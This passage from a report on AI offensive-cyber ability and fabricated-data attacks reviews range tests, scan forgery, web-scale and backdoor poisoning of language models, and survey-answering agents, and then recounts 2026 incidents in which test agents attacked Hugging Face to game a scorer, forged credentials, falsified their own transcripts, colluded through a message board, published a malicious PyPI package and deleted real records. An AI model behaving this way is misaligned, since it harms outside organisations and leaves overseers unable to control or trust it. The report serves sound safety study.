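AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, which limit who could repeat the attack but don't change what the models are capable of. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that when OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. An ordinary customer would therefore have much more trouble than AISI did. But these figures come from OpenAI's own set of requests and don't show how often a determined attacker would succeed after many tries. Refusals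 also wouldn't stop somebody who had stolen the model or was using an open-weight model of similar ability.

The simulated company was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old software and forgotten accounts that build up in a real network. AISI acknowledges that few organisations today run everything on their own premises. These differences may have made the test easier or harder. Cloud login services would have added defences, but real employees fall for phishing and leave passwords in files, and old software tends to have more known flaws. In another project, AISI found that a frontier model could discover a five-step attack on a cloud platform that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The tokens cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

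The goal was also narrow, since AISI did not ask the models to change anything. With the administrator's hash, an attacker could probably have changed the company's research files, which brings the attack close to write access, the third of the five steps. But a forger would also have needed to know which results the company's scientists remembered, which they had copied elsewhere, and which fake results would look wrong to them.

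The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI thinks the findings should be treated as "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget, better software around the model or human advice might have improved the results. This is fair as a description of the models' abilities, since a test can't show the most a model could do. But the success rate in the test is not a floor for real networks. The router mistake, the missing protections and the absence of defenders all made the test easier, so the rate against a well-defended company could be far below 12 out of 12.

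### Cyber time horizons

AISI has too few ranges to measure a trend, so it uses a larger set of short, self-contained tasks instead, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in one program. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. This length, called the model's cyber time horizon, was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

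In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing about 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

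By then, few of the tasks were hard enough to test the models' limits. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Both models were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with 100 million in the ranges. AISI keeps the limit low because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

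The human completion times used for comparison are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest. But the trend does not depend on any one model, since leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, which used different tasks and worked with ten professional security experts, reached a similar figure. It found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

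A rising time horizon means that agents can work through longer technical problems. The tasks are separate exercises that aren't set inside an organisation, so the trend doesn't show how fast agents are getting better at staying hidden or at choosing which records to falsify.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can use an open-weight model without oversight, so defenders have roughly as long to prepare for a new level of ability as the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

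In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI gives the result from the ranges less weight because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

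AISI's July results don't establish the claim in *Sovereign by necessity* that fully autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network is no longer limited to a few closed models. A model that usually stalls a third of the way through The Last Ones has not taken over the network. The two open models AISI tested came out too early to tell whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. AISI had not yet tested Kimi K3, a newer model whose developer planned to publish its parameters at the end of July.

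A full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older, and extra runs don't help if the model fails at the same step each time. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair always solved. On those tasks, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

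Safeguards hardly got in the way. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

### AgentCyberRange

The results so far come mainly from one institute, which does not publish its ranges for others to use. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, presents an open alternative that covers more of an attack and includes some defences. The team tested six combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, performed best.

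The first part of the test covers gaining a foothold, which The Last Ones leaves out. An agent gets only the web address of a real application, such as the website software WordPress, and has to find and exploit its flaws. The 15 applications contained 110 known flaws, 18 of which were zero-days when the team found them. GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1 per cent of the flaws in an average attempt, and 28.2 per cent in at least one of three attempts. When the team told it which pages had flaws and what kind they were, the average rose to 33.0 per cent.

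Finding the right page was a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the flaws that were two actions from the starting page (logging in and opening a menu, for example) but only 11 per cent of those six actions away. It also found flaws the team had not listed, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. That flaw lets an attacker write files outside the intended folder and perhaps tamper with files the program uses.

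In the second part, the agent starts from an entry point and tries to take over as much of an internal network as it can. The eight networks had 156 machines in total, of which 43 lay on a route that the builders had planned and the rest were decoys. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks on average and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 15.0 per cent, not counting 12 runs that Claude refused to continue. Detailed hints about the flaws raised GPT-5.5's score to 46.3 per cent.

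These percentages can't be compared directly with AISI's, which count complete takeovers. The Fudan team also stopped each run after two hours or 500 steps, and its agents spent much of that time on machines with no usable flaw. But both sets of results show that the same model can perform very differently from one attempt to the next. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 failed to exploit a message server with a standard hacking tool, and in another it wrote its own exploit and got in.

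Some of the networks had antivirus software, honeypots (fake systems that exist only to attract intruders) or a simulated defender that reacted to repeated failed logins and noisy scanning. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, agents could change the file and quickly regain access. But they also repeatedly set off honeypots, and their activity left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues concluded that the agents could adapt to a defence that blocked them but were not yet good at avoiding detection. Irregular's evasion scores a few months later fit this conclusion.

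In the Fudan test, the planned route required an agent that had broken into a company's internal wiki to search it for passwords to the company's code store. None of the six systems searched thoroughly enough to find them, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing. An agent planting fake data would need to do a similar search, because internal documents often show which records matter, who checks them and what they check them against. The systems tested, including GPT-5.5, are older than the Astra models, and nobody has published results for GPT-6 Astra on the same task.

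The team scored this part by looking for marker files, which in the harder tasks had to be in a folder that only the machine's administrator can change. An agent that can put a marker there could probably also alter other files on the machine. But no program uses the marker and no employee compares it with anything, so it doesn't face the checks that a false invoice or sensor reading would.

### A live university network

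*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared human professionals and AI agents in penetration tests of the same live university network. In a penetration test, the owner of a network lets people attack it so that they can report its weaknesses. One of the agents was ARTEMIS, which the researchers built to let language models carry out these tests. They found that ARTEMIS compared well with the professionals and cost far less.

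The network was real, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions by hand instead of blocking them as they normally would. The agents therefore never had to deal with being caught. The professionals had at most ten hours of active work within four days of access, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks, so the trial provides little evidence about who would do better with more time. There were also too few participants for a meaningful statistical test of the difference.

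The trial is about a year old, and its models predate Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and both Astra models, so it probably understates what current agents can find. It is still unusual because it used a real network, with the users and old systems that Zero Energy lacked.

Testing whether an AI agent can plant fake data would be much harder in a live network than in a simulated one. A university can let testers look for a way into its student records, but it can hardly let them change grades and wait to see whether anyone notices. In a simulated network, engineers could include a set of financial accounts, keep a second copy elsewhere, and have people or programs compare the two to measure how long an altered entry goes undetected.

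## Experiments on getting fabricated data accepted

In 2019, Mirsky, a computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, and his colleagues tested whether doctors would believe fabricated medical scans. They separately tested whether an attacker could reach a hospital's scans to alter them. Researchers have since run similar experiments on AI training data and online surveys.

### Tumours in CT scans

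A CT scanner uses X-rays to build a three-dimensional image of the body. The hospital stores the image on an internal network, and a radiologist retrieves it to make a diagnosis. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) altered such images with generative adversarial networks. In this method, one neural network makes fakes while a second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other.

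The team trained one generator on lung nodules (small lumps) 10 to 16 millimetres across, which may be cancerous, and another on tiny harmless ones. To alter a scan, the program cut a small cube out of the lung, blanked its centre and had a generator fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The first generator added a tumour, and the second replaced a real one with healthy-looking tissue. The program then added noise to hide the blur and pasted the cube back. It did all this in milliseconds, with no manual editing.

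Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing what the experiment was about. The researchers had used a program to add cancer to 30 scans and remove it from 30 others, and had left 20 alone. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the cases where it was fake. They missed it in 94 per cent of the cases where it had been removed, according to the paper's summary, but the detailed results work out at 90 per cent of patients. On the 20 untouched scans, they got 59 of 60 readings right. They thought a third of the fake tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. The fakes also fooled a cancer-screening program that had won a million-dollar competition.

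The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each type. Fake tumours still deceived them 60 per cent of the time and removals 87 per cent. Each figure comes from only 15 readings, so the true rates could be quite different. The warning also led the radiologists to call genuine scans fake, and they had little confidence in their answers.

Realism mattered a lot here because the only check was a person looking at the image. For comparison, the researchers pasted real nodules from other patients into ten scans. One of the radiologists, who had been told to look for fakes, caught all ten.

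The researchers tested access in a working hospital, with its permission. They waited one night until cleaning staff opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between the scanner and the image network. They scanned a medical dummy to confirm that they could intercept and manipulate the images, which crossed the network unencrypted. Within ten minutes, the device had also captured the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

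People planned and carried out this break-in, and the AI only edited images. The researchers gave the radiologists the scans for the reading trials, so no doctor diagnosed a patient from an image altered inside the hospital. Still, the two results make it likely that the whole attack would have worked at that hospital in 2019. The standard file format for scans allowed the scanner to sign each image, which would have exposed the change, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital system that used this feature.

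### Medical forgery since 2019

Forging a scan takes less expertise now than it did in 2019. The 2019 attack required two specially trained networks, and each took 26 hours to train on one graphics card. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image-editing models can now add or remove lesions in genuine scans from written instructions, and its collection of such edits covers 19 conditions. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested radiologists on chest X-rays from two general-purpose image models, which anyone can use without collecting medical data first.

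Radiologists are somewhat better at spotting images made from scratch by a program. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a 2025 study by Tordjman and colleagues, in which 17 radiologists from twelve hospitals identified 41 per cent of synthetic chest X-rays without prompting and 75 per cent once they knew that some were synthetic. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, when the radiologists saw real patients' scans with one small region changed. A wholly synthetic X-ray is also harder to use against a particular patient, because it has to match the patient's body and any earlier images.

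Software for detecting forged scans has improved too. Some early detectors learned from the output of the 2019 program itself, so they might not recognise fakes from a different generator. *HexMIL* (2026) claims to be the first medical detector that both handles unfamiliar generators and makes its decisions interpretable. *CTForensics* (2026) offers a dataset and a detector for single CT images. It describes plans to extend the work to whole three-dimensional scans, which would let a detector check whether neighbouring slices fit together.

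### Placing false data in training sets

Developers train AI models on text and images from the public web, so an attacker can try to influence a model by changing what is on the web. Security researchers call this poisoning, and it often requires no break-in.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an attacker could get poisoned data into a dataset. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could do this. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and everyone who trains on it downloads the images themselves. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the dataset, or about 40,000 images.

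The researchers bought several of these names but served no images from them. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads of ten datasets that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used the trick, and found none.

To measure the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in the intended way 60 per cent of the time. The 1,000 images made up 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and $60 would have bought far more of them.

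Wikipedia is harder to poison because its editors usually undo vandalism quickly. But developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes on a fixed schedule, and a false edit made just before a page is copied stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have got false edits into the copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

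After the researchers warned the affected organisations, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes, which are fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. Anyone downloading the images can discard those that don't match their hashes. In one dataset for which the researchers had the original files, however, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched. Most of the rest failed because websites had resized or recompressed them. Discarding every mismatch would therefore stop the attack but also throw away most of the usable data.

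### How many documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were not harder to poison, even though they train on more data and a fixed number of false documents makes up a smaller share of it. The team came mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

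Each model was trained on some poisoned documents meant to give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with this backdoor produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. A hundred poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 did in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

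The researchers mixed the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, at random positions, because they had to know exactly how many the model saw to show that 250 are enough and 100 are not. If they had published the documents on websites, they could not have controlled how many survived collection and filtering, and other developers might have trained models on them. An attacker might therefore have to publish far more than 250 documents to get the required 250 into the training data.

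Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, because they did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Getting a model to produce gibberish on cue shows that an attacker can damage it, but provides little evidence about whether it will repeat a fabricated figure as fact.

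### From a web comment to a model's answers

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would arrive if an attacker posted false claims in comment sections across the web. They broke the route into stages, using pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers draw on:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

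= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 would therefore succeed on pages picked at random. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which an automated program could plausibly make. Most attempts would fail because few pages have comments. On pages that do, about 4 per cent of false comments would get through.

The researchers simulated all of this, replacing real comments in saved copies of web pages and testing the posting software only on websites they had set up themselves. Real websites may block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate also relies on one openly published set of filters, and companies with secret filters may remove more data or less.

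Graf and colleagues also tested for something closer to false belief. They trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred statements favouring that company. With 0.1 per cent of the training text poisoned, the largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, preferred those statements 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to users' requests, the figures fell to 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. Larger models lost proportionally more of the effect at this stage, which is mildly reassuring about the assistants people use.

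A backdoor can survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned models during pretraining, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the more effective of two triggers caused this at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other. Without a trigger, the models almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

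Unlike the preference for Boeing, this backdoor grew stronger in larger models. This may be because instruction tuning gives a model a lot of practice at answering questions even-handedly but none at handling a trigger its developers don't know about. The attack also used about 100 million tokens of poisoned data at its main setting, compared with 420,000 in the 2025 study. It still sometimes worked at its lowest setting, around 500,000 tokens. As in the 2025 study, the researchers supplied the documents directly.

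### False data that reached real datasets

Some machine-generated nonsense has entered real datasets outside research experiments. Opponents of AI run programs that feed junk to the software that collects training data. One type, called a tarpit, produces an endless maze of generated pages, and another serves text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three such tools. They found 564 different documents in Common Crawl, from three web addresses that users had disclosed on Reddit. They also found one tarpit page in FineWeb, a released training dataset built by filtering Common Crawl. This is better evidence of insertion than the other poisoning studies offer, because it involved no simulation. However, one page in a finished dataset is far short of 250, and the pages were not designed to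 teach a model a particular behaviour. Zhang and colleagues did not show that the pages had affected a model.

The team also tested whether filters catch this material. About two-thirds of the code samples from one tool contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6 per cent of the samples passed a public set of code filters, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. For tarpit text, a small change in punctuation raised the share that passed a filter from 16.4 to 91.9 per cent. The filters check form, such as whether a document resembles ordinary prose or valid code, but not accuracy, so well-written fabricated data can pass easily.

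### An AI that answers surveys

Researchers often pay people to answer online surveys, and they have long had to deal with respondents who click through without reading. To detect this, they include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree" on one line, or two questions that a careful person would answer consistently.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) reports that the agent passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks and could systematically skew a survey's results. In the abstract, reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood argues that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from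 a human.

Very little fake data can change the result of a close poll. If 505 people out of 1,000 prefer one candidate and 495 the other, eleven fake respondents who choose the second candidate are enough to reverse the lead. But the attacker has to get those eleven into that particular poll, and the company running it usually decides whom to invite.

Several survey researchers accept that an AI agent can pass the checks but doubt that many are doing so in practice. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an opinion article by a data quality specialist, points out that the study shows what agents can do in closed environments. In a real panel, a fake respondent would also have to open an account and get past the platform's controls. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two later articles overstate their case and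 confuse different risks. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply in May 2026.

One member of that group works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, two Prolific employees and a past adviser also co-wrote a study which found that AI agents were not yet infiltrating survey data. This is a conflict of interest, because Prolific would lose business if clients stopped trusting online surveys. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who has studied the integrity of survey data and was not involved in the study, nevertheless called the analysis rigorous.

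Much of the bad data in online surveys comes from people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Litman, who found a global trade in filling out surveys for money, including people who bought and sold worker accounts. Suspected bots often turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English. This makes it less likely that AI caused past oddities in survey data, but it is little reassurance about the future, because people who already fill in surveys under false identities have a reason to use an AI agent and the accounts it would need.

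Honest participants also use AI. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34 per cent of participants on one large platform admitted to using language models for open-ended questions. The paper presents a test set covering three uses of AI: polishing an answer, writing the whole answer and completing an entire survey as an invented person. It finds that signs of AI use can appear in patterns across all of a respondent's answers, as well as in single answers. Looking for these patterns is a better check than adding another trick question, but it may stop being so if someone builds an agent that varies its answers as a person would.

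### Which parts of the attack the experiments tested

| Study | Was the content convincing? | Was insertion tested? | Did the whole attack run without a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues | Yes, to radiologists and a screening program | Yes, but separately, with a dummy's scan | No, people broke in |
| Carlini and colleagues | Poisoned images changed a model's answers | Partly: they measured access but inserted nothing | No |
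| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents created a backdoor | No, they supplied the documents directly | No |
| Graf and colleagues | Clear effect at first, little after instruction tuning | In simulation only | No |
| Hu and colleagues | The backdoor survived later training | No, they supplied the documents directly | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Faulty code passed the filters | Yes, they found material in real datasets | No, people set up the tools |
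| Westwood | Passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks | Only in a closed environment | The agent answered alone, but did not have to enter a live panel |

No AI agent in these studies both broke into a system and falsified its data. Westwood's agent needed the least help, but it was answering a survey, so it had nothing to break into. The hospital attack is the only one in the table that combined a break-in with fake data aimed at particular victims, but people carried out the break-in, a task AI agents have since become much better at.

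An agent as skilled as GPT-6 Astra could perhaps now do that part too, and then run image-editing software that has worked without human help since 2019. It would also have to identify the right patient, alter the scan before a radiologist opened it, and check the result against earlier scans and the doctor's notes. The radiologist can open the scan within minutes of the patient leaving the scanner. Identifying the patient and checking the result require a careful search through the hospital's records, and in the Fudan University tests AI agents were poor at searching the internal documents of the companies they had broken into.

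## What AI agents did to outside systems during tests

The agents in AISI's ranges attacked simulated companies, and ARTEMIS attacked a university that had agreed to it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents in their hacking tests had also attacked real organisations or people without their consent. Staff had told the agents to hack something, but no human had chosen these targets. The strong claim requires that agents carry out attacks nobody asked for, and these cases are the best evidence that they do.

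The agents deleted real records, changed source code, forged login credentials and published malicious software that other people's computers ran. But nobody has reported an agent breaking into an outside organisation and leaving false records that the organisation's staff or systems then used.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some of these were probably impossible, because not every flaw gives an attacker a way in.

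OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examine what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 8 July. Some of those stuck on impossible tasks found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active.

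Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them a way to get the test's answers. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other runs that might show how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Early news coverage, such as Fortune (2026), instead described them as looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how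 the agents found their flags, so they could have passed by submitting them on the first day, without attacking Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's technical report, on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public web. On 11 July, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access on several clusters (groups of servers managed together). In all, they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform.

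Unlike the cyber ranges, which had no security staff, Hugging Face is a working company with people watching its systems, and the agents still got deep inside. But they had resources that few attackers could match. Hundreds of agents worked at once, and OpenAI says that those driving the attack used an extremely large amount of reasoning, so the cost of this attack can't be inferred from the low cost of the runs on Zero Energy.

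In their written reasoning, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined anyway, often because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and another that told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

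### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first ran code on its servers. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but not whose it was. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

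OpenAI learned of the break-in from that announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of its data was affected. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were breaking into the company's internal network. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that two of these were credentials it had replaced after the attack.

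Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the package server. Staff closed off the known routes and restarted the hacking tests two days later. Hugging Face took days to notice a conspicuous outside intruder, while OpenAI took about ten weeks from the first message in May to understand what its own agents were doing, partly because it expected odd behaviour from agents in a hacking test.

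### What the agents changed and forged

On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to change code in a private Hugging Face repository and proposed adding the change to the main code. The proposal triggered the company's automated checks, which ran a small program that made an outside connection. Nobody merged the change, so it never reached a Hugging Face product. This was the closest the agents came to falsifying an outside company's stored data, though they seem to have been seeking further access, since the change contained no false statements.

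The agents were much more successful at forging credentials. They stole the keys that two systems used to sign login tokens and used them to forge their own. OpenAI's package server accepted the forged tokens as an administrator's, and the agents used another to download a private file from a Hugging Face user's account. Checking the signatures didn't stop them because the stolen keys produced valid signatures, as Stuxnet's stolen certificates had.

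An agent also carried out a small but complete false data injection on OpenAI's package server. It got the server to store a program the agent had made under the name of a trusted program that the tests used. Anyone who then requested the trusted program could have received the fake and run it. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that anything had run the fake.

The agents also falsified records of their own behaviour. OpenAI keeps a transcript of each agent's commands and their results, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. These entries showed the agent running one command when the computer had run another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". All the examples they found were small, obvious trials like this, and they saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier entries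 in the authoritative log. The agents said they were trying to fool the scoring program, and they seldom seemed interested in deceiving people.

There may have been more cases. The investigators had six days on site and more text than they could read, so they used AI to search it, and the search missed at least one case they already knew about. A careful forgery would also be harder to find than a test that prints "SPOOFTEST". The evidence was mainly these transcripts and the message board, so an agent that forged its transcript convincingly would have removed some of the evidence against it. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which did not include checking how far the intrusion went. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though Wijk and colleagues say any important removals are marked in their text.

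### A malicious package that 15 systems ran

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and an outside company, Irregular, provided the tests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

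In a later, much longer assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In all four, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected to the real internet.

The incident involving Claude Mythos 5 comes closest to the whole claim. The model was looking for a flag and decided to get it through PyPI, the public registry that most Python software is installed from. It needed an email address to open an account, so it first looked for cryptocurrency and credentials to online payment services to pay for a phone number it could use to register one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's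 database.

The registry's automated defences eventually removed the package, according to a report by the news site BleepingComputer reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets* (2026). By then, other machines had accepted the AI's fabricated package, with no human choosing any step. However, the model didn't have to break in to publish on PyPI, which is a public channel. Security companies also install new packages automatically to inspect them, and some of the 15 systems may have been doing that. This would be weaker evidence of deception than a programmer choosing to use the package.

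Mythos 5 also acted in the reverse order from the strong claim, in which an agent breaks in and then plants fake data. It published a fake first and used it to break in.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model's reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Deleting records and planting false ones both require write access, so the model probably had the access it needed to plant them. But producing plausible false records is a very different task from deleting real ones, and nothing suggests that the model tried it.

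In the third incident, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could see was real, wrongly concluded that it was an elaborate copy, and broke into outside accounts. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. Anthropic thinks the model may have stopped by luck, because the attack usually continued when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

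### What the models took to be real

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that interpretation for Mythos 5. Its researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of the same evidence without the surrounding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue the task.

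The record of such an attack can mislead automated monitors even if the model doesn't intend it to. Anthropic tested monitoring programs that look for sabotage in a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that nothing was real. As far as Anthropic can tell, Mythos 5 did not set out to fabricate a record for its overseers.

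### Invented people and a maintainer who refused

AISI discovered its incident on 28 July 2026, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

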